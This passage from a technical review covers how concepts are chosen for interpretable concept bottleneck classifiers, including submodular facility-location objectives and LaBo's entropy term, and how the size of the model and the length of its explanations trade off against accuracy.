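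Random numbers did almost as well as the importance scores, losing one point on Movie Genre and almost nothing elsewhere. The importance scores helped more with detection. Without them, the F1 score fell from 92.9 to 78.6 on DBpedia and from 84.5 to 71.9 on Movie Genre. Grouping did most to keep the list short, which makes sense because a concept's importance score stays the same even when a near-duplicate is already in the model, so only the groups prevent redundancy. CT-CBM builds its set step by step, but unlike forward selection, it doesn't measure what a candidate adds to the concepts already chosen.

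Label leakage could also explain the near-tie. The fine-tuned embedding already separates the classes, and the concept layer is trained to predict both the concepts and the label. Its twelve continuous scores can easily encode the label, since three numbers are enough to distinguish four news categories. If the scores do leak the label, the choice of concepts matters little.

### Matching a black-box teacher

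*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) adapts OMP by replacing the target labels with the outputs of a "teacher", a black-box classifier trained on the internal states of a frozen language model. Its candidates are tens of thousands of unnamed features from a sparse autoencoder. An automated procedure names the features only after the system has chosen them, whereas every candidate elsewhere in this section had a description before selection.

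Each round has four stages. A least-squares fit predicts the teacher's outputs from the features chosen so far, plus a constant, and leaves a residual $R$ with one column per class. The system takes the texts with the largest residuals and finds the words in them that influence the teacher but not the current classifier. It draws up a shortlist of features that are strongly active on those words in enough different texts. Finally, it scores each feature $j$ on the shortlist by

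$$s_j=\frac{\lVert c_j^{\top}R\rVert}{\lVert c_j\rVert},$$

where $c_j$ is the feature's column of activations, and adds the one with the highest score. This is the OMP criterion for several outputs. As with the group penalty, what counts is the length of the vector of covariances with all the classes.

The rounds end when no good candidate is left, when accuracy on validation texts comes close enough to the teacher's, when progress stalls, or at a fixed limit. The final head is trained on the true labels. Each training step cuts off the list of features at a random point, so that the head can also predict from the first few features alone.

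Stammer and colleagues tested this on AG News and on PubMed-20k, where the task is to label the role of each sentence in a medical abstract. They used two kinds of teacher. One was a small network trained on the task. The other had no training for it and simply read its answer from the next-word probabilities of a small chat model. Accuracy here is the average over classes:

| Dataset and teacher | Teacher | Selected features | Linear head on all active features |
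|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, trained | 90.54% | 90.36% with 94 | 90.42% with 31,477 |
| PubMed-20k, trained | 76.05% | 76.03% with 100 | 73.58% with 25,893 |
| AG News, untrained | 69.68% | 70.50% with 30 | 88.25% with 9,710 |
| PubMed-20k, untrained | 27.88% | 43.81% with 23 | 70.92% with 7,853 |

With a trained teacher, about 0.3% of the features were enough to match the full set on AG News and beat it by 2.5 points on PubMed-20k, where the head on all 25,893 features probably overfits. With an untrained teacher, the method performed far worse than the pool allowed. The pool contained features that could reach 70.92% on PubMed-20k, but the residual of a teacher that is right 28% of the time is poor at identifying them. A weak teacher can also end the search too soon, because one of the stopping conditions is matching the teacher's accuracy. Anyone with good labels could avoid both problems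 by running OMP on those labels instead.

An ablation on six image datasets compared the full method with random selection. The full method used 145 features on average and ended 0.4 points below the teacher in accuracy, while random selection used 231 and ended 2.1 points below. Almost all of that difference comes from one dataset of skin lesions, where random selection was 11.7 points below the teacher and the full method 2.2. On the other five, both averaged about 0.1 points below the teacher, but random selection used 192 features and the full method 85. So on most of these tasks, careful selection shortened the list of features but didn't make the classifier more accurate. Stammer and colleagues didn't repeat this ablation on text.

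Even the shorter lists are long for a reader. On AG News, the classifier needed the first 63 of its 94 features to reach 90% of its final accuracy. The features' names also describe them only roughly. When one language model described a feature and another used the description to predict where the feature would be active, the predictions had an average correlation with actual activity of 0.47 on AG News and 0.53 on PubMed-20k, so the descriptions account for only about a quarter of the variation in activity.

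Bhan and colleagues needed only 12 concepts to match the accuracy of these 94 features on AG News, but their selection rule may not explain the difference. Their concept scores come from a layer trained on the labels, on top of a model fine-tuned for the task, while the sparse autoencoder's features come from a language model not trained to classify news. A fair comparison of the two rules would have to run both on the same score matrix.

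## Balancing discriminability and coverage with a submodular objective

Forward selection can go badly wrong because R² is not submodular. One response is to replace fit during selection with an objective for which greedy selection always comes reasonably close to the best possible value. The usual objective is the sum of discriminability, which is how strongly a concept's scores separate the classes, and coverage, which is how well the chosen concepts represent the whole candidate pool.

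### Submodular and monotone functions

A set function $F$ gives a number to every set of concepts. It is submodular if, whenever $S$ is contained in $T$ and the concept $c$ is in neither,

$$F(S\cup\{c\})-F(S)\;\ge\;F(T\cup\{c\})-F(T).$$

It is monotone if adding a concept never lowers its value, so that $F(S)\le F(T)$.

The number of reviews to which at least one chosen concept applies is both monotone and submodular. Adding a concept never lowers this number. "Mentions the pool" might add 80 reviews to an empty set but only 30 to a set that already contains "mentions the spa", because many reviews mention both. R² is monotone on the data used for fitting but not submodular.

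If each concept has a fixed value and $F$ adds these values up, both sides of the inequality are equal. Such a function is called modular, and the best set of k concepts is the k with the highest values. A weighted sum of submodular functions is also submodular if none of the weights is negative.

### Why greedy selection reaches 63%

Suppose $F$ is monotone and submodular, and is zero on the empty set, which also makes it non-negative. Let $S^*$ be the best set of k concepts, with value OPT, and let $S_i$ be the greedy set after $i$ steps. Then

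$$\text{OPT}\;\le\;F(S_i\cup S^*)\;\le\;F(S_i)+\sum_{c\in S^*}\big[F(S_i\cup\{c\})-F(S_i)\big]\;\le\;F(S_i)+k\big[F(S_{i+1})-F(S_i)\big].$$

The first step holds because $F$ is monotone. The second holds because $F$ is submodular. If we add the members of $S^*$ to $S_i$ one at a time, each increases $F$ by at most as much as it would if we added it directly to $S_i$. The third holds because the greedy rule takes the largest gain available, and $S^*$ has only k members.

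So every step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to OPT. The gap starts at OPT, because $F$ is zero on the empty set, and after k steps

$$F(S_k)\;\ge\;\Big(1-\big(1-\tfrac1k\big)^k\Big)\,\text{OPT}\;\ge\;\Big(1-\tfrac1e\Big)\,\text{OPT}.$$

Greedy selection guarantees at least 75% of the best value when choosing two concepts, 65% when choosing ten, and 63% for any number. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved this in 1978. These are worst-case bounds, and greedy selection usually gets much closer to the best value.

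Submodularity also allows a shortcut called lazy evaluation. A candidate's gain never increases as the set grows, so a gain computed at an earlier step is an upper bound on the current one. The algorithm sorts the candidates by their last computed gains and recomputes only the top one. If the new gain is still larger than the next candidate's old gain, no other candidate can do better, and the algorithm adds the top candidate without recomputing the rest. Otherwise, it moves that candidate down to its new position and repeats the process.

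Schreiber, Bilmes and Noble (2020) describe *apricot*, a Python package that offers lazy evaluation, mainly for choosing examples from large datasets. A concept pool is small enough not to need it. Choosing 50 concepts from 500 takes 23,775 gain calculations, and for the objectives below each calculation is one pass over a list of 500 numbers. Lazy evaluation would also be unsafe with R², because a concept's gain can grow as other concepts are selected.

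### From summarising documents to choosing concepts

The idea came to concept selection from extractive summarisation, which chooses a few sentences to represent a collection of documents. In *A Class of Submodular Functions for Document Summarization*, Lin and Bilmes (2011) wanted summaries that were both representative and varied. Maximum marginal relevance, a popular method at the time, scored each sentence by its relevance minus its similarity to the closest sentence already chosen. Lin and Bilmes showed that the corresponding objective is submodular but not monotone, because a redundant sentence can lower it, so the 63% guarantee doesn't apply.

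They solved this by rewarding diversity instead of penalising redundancy. They group the sentences into clusters, give each sentence a value, and take the square root of the total value chosen from each cluster. Suppose a summary already contains a sentence worth 4. Adding a sentence worth 9 from the same cluster raises the reward by √13 − √4, or about 1.6. Adding one worth 4 from a new cluster raises it by √4, or 2, so the objective favours the less valuable sentence. Adding a sentence never lowers the reward, and the guarantee still holds.

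Lin and Bilmes discuss facility location as one measure of coverage. It is named after the problem of opening a few facilities so that every customer has one nearby. Here the customers are all the candidate concepts, and the facilities are the chosen ones. Coverage is the sum, over all candidates, of the similarity to the nearest chosen concept. A new concept improves a candidate's coverage only if it is more similar to that candidate than any concept already chosen. As the set grows, the best similarity so far never falls, so the gain from adding a given concept never increases, which makes the function submodular. It is also monotone and non-negative if no similarity is negative, so negative cosines need to be set to zero first.

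### LaBo's objective

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, brought facility location to concept bottleneck models for images. They presented their system, LaBo, at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2023. For each class $y$ it chooses a set $C_y$ from that class's candidates $S_y$ by maximising

$$F(C_y)=\alpha\sum_{c\in C_y}D(c)\;+\;\beta\sum_{c'\in S_y}\max_{c\in C_y}\phi(c',c).$$

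The second sum is facility location, where $\phi$ is the cosine between the embeddings of two concepts. The first sum is discriminability. To calculate it, LaBo averages the similarity between concept $c$ and the training images of each class, then divides by the total over classes to get shares that add up to 1:

$$p(y'\mid c)=\frac{\text{Sim}(y',c)}{\sum_{y''}\text{Sim}(y'',c)},\qquad D(c)=\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid c)\log p(y'\mid c).$$

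$D(c)$ is the negative of the entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread. It ranges from $-\log N$, when all N classes have equal shares, to 0, when one class has the entire share.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Prompt GPT-3 with five templates, such as "describe what the axolotl looks like", until there are 500 sentences for each class.
2. Use a smaller language model to split the sentences into short concepts, and remove class names.
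3. Within each class, greedily choose k concepts, 50 by default.
4. Pool the chosen concepts of all the classes and score every image on them with CLIP.
5. Train a linear head on the scores.

Yang and colleagues tuned α and β on development data separate from the test images. In their comparison, the full objective beat random selection and each of its two terms alone, though the differences were small when labelled images were plentiful.

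Choosing within each class ensures that every class gets its share of concepts, but it has two weaknesses. The coverage term compares concepts only with others proposed for the same class, so two classes can end up with nearly identical concepts. Also, $D(c)$ doesn't depend on $y$, even though the aim is to find concepts that match class $y$ and few others. If GPT-3 wrote a concept for "horse" that matches mostly trucks, the concept would score as well as one that matches mostly horses.

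### Two problems with the entropy term

The objective as written is not necessarily monotone, although Yang and colleagues describe it that way. $D(c)$ is never positive, so adding a concept lowers the objective whenever the concept's weighted entropy is greater than the weighted coverage it adds. With four classes and both weights at 1, a concept spread evenly over the classes has an entropy of 1.386, and few concepts add that much coverage late in the selection.

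The repair is simple. Add log N to every concept's score, so that

$$D^+(c)=\log N+D(c)\;\ge\;0.$$

This shift raises every candidate's gain by the same amount at each step, so the greedy choice doesn't change. It also raises the total for every set of k concepts by the same amount, so the best set doesn't change either. The shifted function is monotone, and the 63% guarantee holds for it. *RUBRIC* (2026), a method for choosing synthetic training examples, proves the same guarantee for an objective of this form, which adds non-negative scores to a facility location term.

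The second problem affects which concepts get chosen. Embedding similarities usually have a large common baseline, so dividing them by their total gives shares that are nearly equal. Here are shifted scores for three concepts in a task with four classes:

| Average similarity to each class | Shifted score |
|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.003 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.054 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.446 |

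The first concept favours one class by 0.05, which may be a large difference for an embedding model, but its score is almost zero. The second also favours a class by 0.05 but scores 16 times as much, only because its similarities are lower overall, so the score partly measures how far a concept is from all the classes.

These small differences are probably why LaBo's published weights look so lopsided. The discriminability weight is 10 million on ten of the 11 datasets and 100 million on ImageNet, while the coverage weight ranges from 0 to 100. Each dataset has six amounts of training data, which makes 66 settings. The best coverage weight was zero in 11 of them, including all six for ImageNet. The objective is then modular, so greedy selection ranks the concepts by discriminability alone.

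A better remedy is to increase the contrast before computing the entropy. One way is to replace each similarity $s$ with $e^{s/\tau}$, where τ is a small positive number, and then take shares. This cancels out any common baseline. With τ = 0.05, the first two concepts in the table both score 0.118. τ needs tuning on development data too.

### The hotel concepts again

The hotel example has a single satisfaction label, so we can use each concept's correlation with it as discriminability and run the selection once over the whole pool. With both weights at 1, the gains are:

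| Candidate | First step | After B | After B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: friendly staff | 3.27 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| B: good service | 3.30 | | |
| C: clean room | 2.80 | 1.15 | |
| D: breakfast | 2.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

B comes first, although A predicts satisfaction slightly better, because B is closer to the other concepts. Its cosines with the whole pool, including 1 for itself, add up to 2.72, against 2.67 for A. Once B is selected, A adds only 0.08 of coverage, so C comes second by a wide margin. A comes third because of its correlation with satisfaction.

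The result depends on the coverage weight:

| Coverage weight | Order of choice | R² of first two | R² of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C | 0.368 | 0.479 |
| 0.3 | A, C, B | 0.473 | 0.479 |
| 1 | B, C, A | 0.453 | 0.479 |
| 2 | B, C, D | 0.453 | 0.463 |

With no weight on coverage, this is the same ranking that picked two near-duplicates. A small weight fixes this, and any value between 0.21 and 0.40 gives the best pair, A and C. Above 0.40, the most central concept comes first, and above 1.19, breakfast comes third even though it barely predicts satisfaction.

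Breakfast is selected because every candidate can cover itself. After B and C, adding D raises coverage by 0.50, all of it from D covering itself. A concept unlike anything else in the pool always has this advantage. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) describes the same problem in selecting training examples, where facility location favours outliers and so picks the noisiest data. The paper proposes a version in which no example can cover itself, and proves that this version is still monotone and submodular.

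That repair would backfire here. Without self-coverage, selecting B leaves B itself uncovered, and the concept that covers it best is its near-duplicate A. With both weights at 1, A's second-step gain rises to 1.52 and C's falls to 1.05, so the selection becomes A and B again. For concepts, it is safer to keep self-coverage and remove weak candidates before selection, as long as the filter allows for concepts that are useful only in combination.

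The size of the pool and the duplicates in it also change how much coverage counts. The coverage sum has one term per candidate, so the same β gives coverage far more influence in a pool of 400 than in a pool of four. Dividing the sum by the number of candidates prevents this. Each duplicate also adds a term to the sum. Suppose the language model had written nine more versions of the breakfast concept, D, each with a cosine of 0.95 to D and to the other versions, and the same cosines as D to the rest of the pool. With both weights at 1, a breakfast concept would be selected first, with a gain of 10.85 against 7.30 for a clean room. Because coverage represents whatever the language model happened to propose, removing duplicates beforehand is even more important here than for L1 or forward selection.

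### What the guarantee leaves out

Greedy selection is guaranteed to find a set with a high value of $F$. How well that set classifies reviews depends on how closely $F$ corresponds to accuracy, which the proof does not establish.

In the hotel pool, four of the six pairs (A and C, B and C, A and D, and B and D) have exactly the same coverage, 3.42, but their R² ranges from 0.473 down to 0.346. Pairing the staff concept with a clean room gives the same coverage as pairing it with breakfast, so the choice between them depends only on discriminability.

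Even as a statement about $F$, the guarantee can be very weak. With both weights at 1, the best pair is A and C, with a value of 4.47, and greedy selection reaches 4.45. For two concepts, greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 75% of the best value, but even the worst of the six pairs, C and D, reaches 76%, with a value of 3.40. Every pair meets the guarantee because any concept provides a lot of coverage.

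The objective also scores discriminability one concept at a time, so it misses combinations like the cheap and luxurious hotels. Explained variance accounts for combinations, but it requires inverting a correlation matrix, which amplifies errors in the correlations when there is little data. Facility location needs only the pairwise correlations. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) discusses this trade-off for choosing a few AI benchmarks that predict a model's results on the rest. Avoiding the inversion is a real advantage with 500 scored texts and 600 candidates.

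### Adapting the objective to text

Chen, Li and He (2024), in *Concept Based Continuous Prompts for Interpretable Text Classification*, adapted LaBo's objective to text to explain continuous prompts. These are lists of numbers learned in training and added to a language model's input to improve the model's performance on a task. GPT-4o wrote candidate concepts for each class of SST-2, IMDB (film reviews) and AG News. The system selected some for each class and combined their embeddings to imitate the prompt. With BERT-Large, trained on all of SST-2, the imitation of a one-token prompt reached 90.7% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for the original.

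Their coverage formula, however, adds up each candidate's similarity to all the chosen concepts, whereas facility location counts only its similarity to the nearest one. A near-duplicate therefore gets full credit for candidates that are already covered. Their discriminability term is also a plain sum over concepts, so the whole objective is modular and does nothing to prevent redundancy. On the hotel pool, it would give B 3.30 and A 3.27 and choose both. They describe the coverage term as facility location, so the sum in the published formula may be a misprint for a maximum. Their main experiments compare the finished explanations with the original prompts and with a 1,500-word vocabulary, and don't show how much the selection rule contributed.

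A more careful adaptation would start with a language model's yes/no answers. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) uses such answers as inputs to a logistic regression, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing and answering the questions. Averaging the answers to a question within a class gives the share of that class's texts that get a yes. These shares can replace LaBo's average image similarities, and they have much more contrast because an irrelevant concept can have a share near zero.

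But yes rates bring a new problem, because they can give rare concepts high scores. With four classes of 125 reviews each, a concept that gets a single yes among all 500 reviews has the maximum shifted score, 1.386, because one class has the entire share. A concept with yes rates of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% scores only 0.446, although it is far more useful. The score also treats a question and its negation differently. Reversing every answer for the second concept changes its rates to 30%, 90%, 90% and 90% and lowers its score to 0.072, although the answers contain the same information.

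Mutual information solves both problems. When the classes are equally large, the shifted entropy score is how much information a "yes" answer gives about the class. Mutual information averages this with the information from a "no", weighting each by how often that answer occurs. The rare concept scores 0.003, and the useful one scores 0.166 whichever way the question is phrased. Mutual information is never negative, so the objective needs no shift.

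The simplest similarity for coverage is the cosine between sentence embeddings of the concepts. It has the weaknesses described earlier, such as placing "friendly" close to "rude". *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026), which uses facility location to choose benchmark questions, also reports that if the similarities are so sparse that each item covers only a handful of others, all the gains are nearly equal and the order of selection is largely arbitrary.

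The alternative is to use the squared correlation between two concepts' scores, as *Submodular Benchmark Selection* does for benchmarks. On the hotel pool with both weights at 1, this selects A, then C, then D. A and C are the best pair, and adding D gives the best set of three. This is partly luck, because D comes third for being unrelated to everything else, and a useless concept would have had the same advantage.

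For a text task, then, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Remove duplicates, and score the remaining candidates on a few hundred labelled texts.
2. Calculate each concept's mutual information with the label, and drop those that look no better than chance.
3. Calculate the similarities between concepts, set any negative ones to zero, and divide the coverage sum by the number of candidates.
4. Run greedy selection with several coverage weights, including zero.
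5. Fit a linear head on each selection and keep the weight that gives the best accuracy on texts not used so far.

Including zero in step 4 shows whether the coverage term helps. Selecting from the whole pool at once is usually better than selecting class by class, because the same concept often appears in several classes' lists. The exception is a task with many classes, where a single selection might leave some classes with no useful concepts.

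### Penalties and determinants

The exact form of the redundancy penalty matters. Minimum-redundancy maximum-relevance ranking subtracts the average overlap with the concepts already selected, so B's score in the hotel example rose when C joined the set, even though B was just as redundant as before. Using the largest overlap instead, as maximum marginal relevance does, would have left B's score unchanged.

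A determinantal point process favors diverse sets by giving each set a probability proportional to the determinant of its similarity matrix. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) explains that this determinant is the squared volume that the items' vectors span. For two concepts with embeddings of length one, the determinant is $1-\cos^2$, which is 0.154 for A and B and 0.840 for A and C. Multiplying each embedding by the concept's correlation with satisfaction also accounts for discriminability, and A and C then have the largest determinant of the six pairs.

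The two terms need balancing here too. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026), which looks for sets of strings that are both varied and good, found it essential to tune the scale of the quality term. Diversity doesn't always help much. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026), a greedy determinantal method for choosing reference examples was only slightly better than random choice.

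A determinant differs from facility location mainly in that it depends only on the chosen concepts, so it favours any set whose members differ from one another, even if they are all unusual. Facility location also compares the chosen concepts with the candidates left out, so it starts with central ones. One of Wang and Paschke's five selection rules is facility location without discriminability, which they call "orthogonality selection", though that name fits a determinant better.

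### Evidence from choosing rubric criteria

Recent work on rubrics deals with nearly the same problem in text. A rubric is a list of criteria, such as "states the total value of the contract", for judging an answer. Language models can propose hundreds of criteria, but a usable rubric needs far fewer.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, compared a diversity objective with random choice. Their data consists of pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. A language model writes criteria to explain each preference, and revises them until they identify the preferred answer. Greedy selection then chooses a set $R$ by maximising

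$$\tfrac12\log\det\Big(I+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2|R|}E_R^{\top}E_R\Big),$$

where the columns of $E_R$ are the criteria's embeddings and ε is a constant. There is no discriminability term, because every candidate has already explained at least one preference. The division by $|R|$ means that a redundant criterion can lower the objective. This gives a natural stopping point, which they reached at about 60 criteria, but it gives up the 63% guarantee.

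A judge model using these criteria picked the better answer 82.27% of the time on the benchmark RewardBench2, against 79.11% with randomly chosen criteria. On RM-Bench it scored 88.11%, against 86.80%. This is direct evidence that diversity helps on text, but the judge receives all its criteria in a prompt, where redundant ones can interfere with its judgments. A linear head only assigns weights to the criteria, so it may gain less from diversity.

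Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, measured the possible gain from better selection on four tasks from due diligence, the checking of documents before a business deal. For each task, a language model proposed 336 to 478 criteria, and an expert's rubric contained 58 to 73. They scored each selection by the share of the expert's criteria that a language-model judge matched to at least one selected candidate.

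They compared two ways of ordering the same candidates. The first ranks each candidate by its average cosine similarity to its five nearest neighbours, on the theory that ideas the model repeats are important. The second selects greedily using the expert's rubric, each time adding the candidate that matches the most criteria not yet covered.

| Candidates selected | Ranking by repetition | Greedy, with the expert's rubric |
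|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% |
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

The full pool matches 87.6%, so 60 well-chosen criteria do as well as all of them. The gap between greedy selection and ranking by repetition is very large, but greedy selection uses the answers here, which no practical method would have. Ranking by repetition is also a weak baseline, since it puts near-duplicates at the top. Karkehabadi and colleagues suggest facility location as a remedy but did not test it. Asking a language model to prune the list lowered their combined measure of precision and recall by 9.8 points compared with keeping every candidate.

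Other rubric systems put discriminability first. *Rubricon* (2026) starts with the rubric that best separates strong answers from weak ones, then fills gaps in it with non-redundant criteria from the rejected rubrics. Like LaBo's objective, this combines discriminability and coverage, but it has no formula to balance them. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, choose the criteria that are most informative about the quality of the answers at hand. Using half the criteria, their training method came within 0.1 points of a standard method that checks them all. They assume that all the criteria reflect a single underlying quality, which makes coverage less important. That assumption may be reasonable for satisfaction with a hotel, but it doesn't suit a task such as sorting news into topics, where different classes need different evidence.

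## How many concepts to keep and how long explanations become

All these selection rules need a stopping point, whether a budget, a penalty strength or a minimum gain. To choose one, we must first decide what to count, because papers use "the number of concepts" for three different quantities, and the same model can have few concepts by one count and many by another.

### Three ways to count

A fictional hotel sorts complaints into three classes: housekeeping, restaurant and billing. A concept scores 1 if the complaint has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and the linear head has these weights:

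| Concept | Housekeeping | Restaurant | Billing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports dirt | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions the bed | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions towels | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports a smell | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions a meal | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Reports slow service | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Disputes a charge | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Asks for a refund | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The whole model uses eight concepts. If a language model does the scoring, it has to answer eight questions about every new complaint.

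The number of effective concepts (NEC) is an average over classes. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, define it as

$$\text{NEC}=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf 1\{W_{cj}\neq 0\},$$

which counts the non-zero weights and divides by the number of classes, C. Housekeeping has four, restaurant three and billing two, so the NEC is 9/3 = 3.

A single prediction can depend on even fewer concepts. The complaint "the sheets were filthy" reports dirt and mentions the bed, so the contributions to housekeeping are 3 and 2, and the explanation has two concepts. With continuous scores, few contributions are exactly zero, so this count needs a cut-off. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) sort the contributions by absolute size and count how many of the largest it takes to reach 95% of the total. They call the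 average count the number of contributing concepts (NCC).

In the filthy sheets example, the explanation uses two concepts for housekeeping, one for restaurant (dirt) and none for billing. The main formula averages over all three classes, which gives an explanation length of 1. De Santis and colleagues also allow counting only the concepts for the predicted class, which gives 2 and is closer to what a reader sees.

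Standardising the scores makes explanations longer, because an absent concept then has a negative score instead of zero. Suppose each concept applies to 20% of complaints. A "yes" becomes 2 and a "no" becomes −0.5. With the same weights, the contributions to housekeeping are 6 for dirt, 4 for the bed, −1 for towels and −0.5 for the smell. It now takes three concepts to reach 95%, and the third is that the guest did not mention towels. Using photographs of 200 bird species, Srivastava and colleagues found that absent concepts, such as "NOT a red crest on the head", made up 23% of the top five reasons in the model of Oikarinen and colleagues, compared with 0.6% in their own model.

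### Why a sparse head can still use most of the pool

Because an L1 penalty gives each class its own short list, the lists together can cover most of the pool. If each of C classes picked n concepts at random from a pool of M, the share of the pool in use would be about

$$1-\Big(1-\frac nM\Big)^C.$$

Picking five concepts at random for each of 1,000 classes from a pool of 4,521 would use 67% of the pool, or about 3,000 concepts. Picking ten per class would use 89%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real selections aren't random and similar classes share concepts.

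*Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) examines Oikarinen and colleagues' ImageNet model, which has 1,000 classes, a pool of 4,521 concepts and a sparse head. For an average image, 4,238 of the concepts affected the score of at least one class. For the bird photographs, nearly all 212 concepts did.

Most text tasks have far fewer classes, so the whole model is smaller. In a two-class task with a single total, the model's size equals its NEC.

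### How accuracy changes with size

Yang and colleagues varied the number of concepts that LaBo selects for each class. These are average accuracies over 11 image datasets, for different numbers of training images:

| Concepts selected per class | 1 image per class | 4 per class | 16 per class | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.89% | 61.76% | 69.61% | 78.95% |
| 5 | 52.54% | 67.22% | 75.62% | 83.83% |
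| 10 | 58.00% | 69.90% | 77.43% | 84.66% |
| 25 | 61.72% | 71.39% | 79.04% | 85.26% |
| 50 | 63.03% | 71.88% | 79.10% | 85.71% |

With all the training images, going from one concept per class to five adds 4.9 points, and going from five to 50 adds only 1.9. With one image per class, going from five to 50 adds 10.5 points. This is probably because one image gives little evidence about which concepts are reliable, so the head does better by averaging over many. LaBo also starts with a higher weight between each concept and the class GPT-3 proposed it for, so extra concepts add knowledge that doesn't come from the images.

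LaBo passes its weights through a softmax, which makes all of them positive, so every class uses every concept in the model. On a dataset with 100 classes, the "one concept per class" in the first row therefore means an NEC of 100, and that row does not show the accuracy of one-concept explanations. The table shows how the size of the whole model affects accuracy, but gives little information about how short an explanation can be.

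Wang and Paschke measured the effect of NEC more directly, on CIFAR-10. They used Post-hoc CBM, a model whose concepts come from a public knowledge graph, and raised its elastic-net penalty until NEC fell to the target value. They did the same with their own tree-shaped model, in which a prediction uses only the concepts on its path through the tree.

| Model | No penalty | NEC of 5 | NEC of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
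| Post-hoc CBM | 91.36% (NEC of 57) | 85.85% | 84.41% |
| Tree | 91.68% (NEC of 7) | 90.66% | 90.61% |

The flat model lost 5.5 points when its NEC fell from 57 to 5. Some of that loss may be due to shrinkage. To reach an NEC of 3, the tree needed a penalty of only 0.1, compared with 1.3 for the flat model, so its weights shrank less. Refitting both heads on the selected concepts would show how much of the loss comes from having fewer concepts.

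### Comparing methods at equal NEC

A longer explanation usually brings higher accuracy, so comparing one method at an NEC of 57 with another at 5 is a poor way to judge whose concepts are better. The problem is worse with embedding scores, because each score is a weighted sum of the d numbers in the input's embedding. With d sufficiently different concepts, the scores determine the whole embedding, so the head can reproduce any linear classifier built on it, whatever the concepts mean. Srivastava and colleagues proved that with k random concepts, the expected squared error in approximating such a classifier has an upper bound proportional to 1 − k/d, which reaches zero at k = d. Embeddings often have several hundred numbers, about as many as a generated pool has concepts.

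They therefore compare methods at the same NEC. They fit the head at 50 penalty strengths, take the fit whose NEC is closest to the target, and remove the smallest weights until the NEC is exact. They report accuracy at an NEC of 5 and the average over NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. These are the results with CLIP embeddings:

| Method | CIFAR-10, NEC of 5 | CIFAR-10, average | ImageNet, NEC of 5 | ImageNet, average |
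|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | 88.55% | 88.63% | 59.74% | 62.70% |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | 84.05% | 85.43% | 52.88% | 62.24% |
| LaBo | 78.69% | 82.05% | 24.27% | 45.53% |
| Random concept layer | 67.55% | 77.45% | 18.04% | 39.63% |

On ImageNet, VLG-CBM leads Oikarinen and colleagues' method by only 0.5 points on average but by 6.9 points at an NEC of 5. Comparing the methods only at a high NEC would have missed most of this difference. LaBo's figures are low partly because of how it was tested. LaBo has no way to set the NEC, so Srivastava and colleagues fitted a sparse head to concepts that LaBo had chosen for a dense one.

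Equal NEC isn't enough to make a comparison fair. VLG-CBM uses an object detector to label its training images, but checks each concept only on images of the classes for which a language model proposed it, so learning to recognise the concept is nearly the same as learning to recognise the class. The label-corrected text scores of Sun and colleagues have much the same effect. De Santis and colleagues gave VLG-CBM random words as concepts, and at an NCC of only about 1.5 it still came close to the accuracy of an ordinary black-box classifier on the bird photographs. Much of its lead in the table may therefore come from how it labels images.

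Showing only the five most important concepts of a long explanation can leave out most of what determined the prediction. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on the birds by keeping only the five largest weights for each class, without refitting. This changed 0.12% of predictions for VLG-CBM, which they had trained at an NEC of 5, but 49% for Oikarinen and colleagues' model and 81% for LaBo, neither of which had a limit on NEC. For one bird, LaBo's five largest contributions were 0.02 each, while all the others added up to about 41, so those five concepts explain almost nothing about the prediction.

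NEC also has a weakness when there are few classes, which is common with text. An NEC of 5 limits a three-class model to 15 concepts, and a two-class model with a single total to five. But guests can be satisfied for dozens of reasons, even if any one review mentions only three or four. De Santis and colleagues therefore proposed NCC, which limits the length of each explanation without limiting how many concepts the model can use overall.

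They also used it to compare methods on images. Their own model starts from features that a trained black-box classifier already uses, and GPT-4.1 names these features and labels example images for them. On ImageNet, this model reached 72.18% accuracy at an NCC of 5 and averaged 73.64% over NCCs from 5 to 30. Oikarinen and colleagues' model reached 62.20% and 69.08%. Accuracy at an NCC of 5 was therefore 1.5 points below the average with the first set of concepts and 6.9 points below with the second. The number of concepts a task needs depends on how good the concepts are, so a number that works for one pool may not work for another.

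### How many concepts people can use

The main evidence on length is still Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, in which people recognised fewer of the concepts in a photograph as the list got longer. When participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, 28% preferred 8, 33% preferred 16, 21% preferred 32 and 6% preferred 64, which leaves about 12% for 4. A limit of 8 would therefore be enough for about 40% of participants, and a limit of 16 for about 73%. Some wrote that they wanted as few concepts as possible. Others would accept 32 because it was the most accurate option, and others chose 16 because longer lists added little accuracy.

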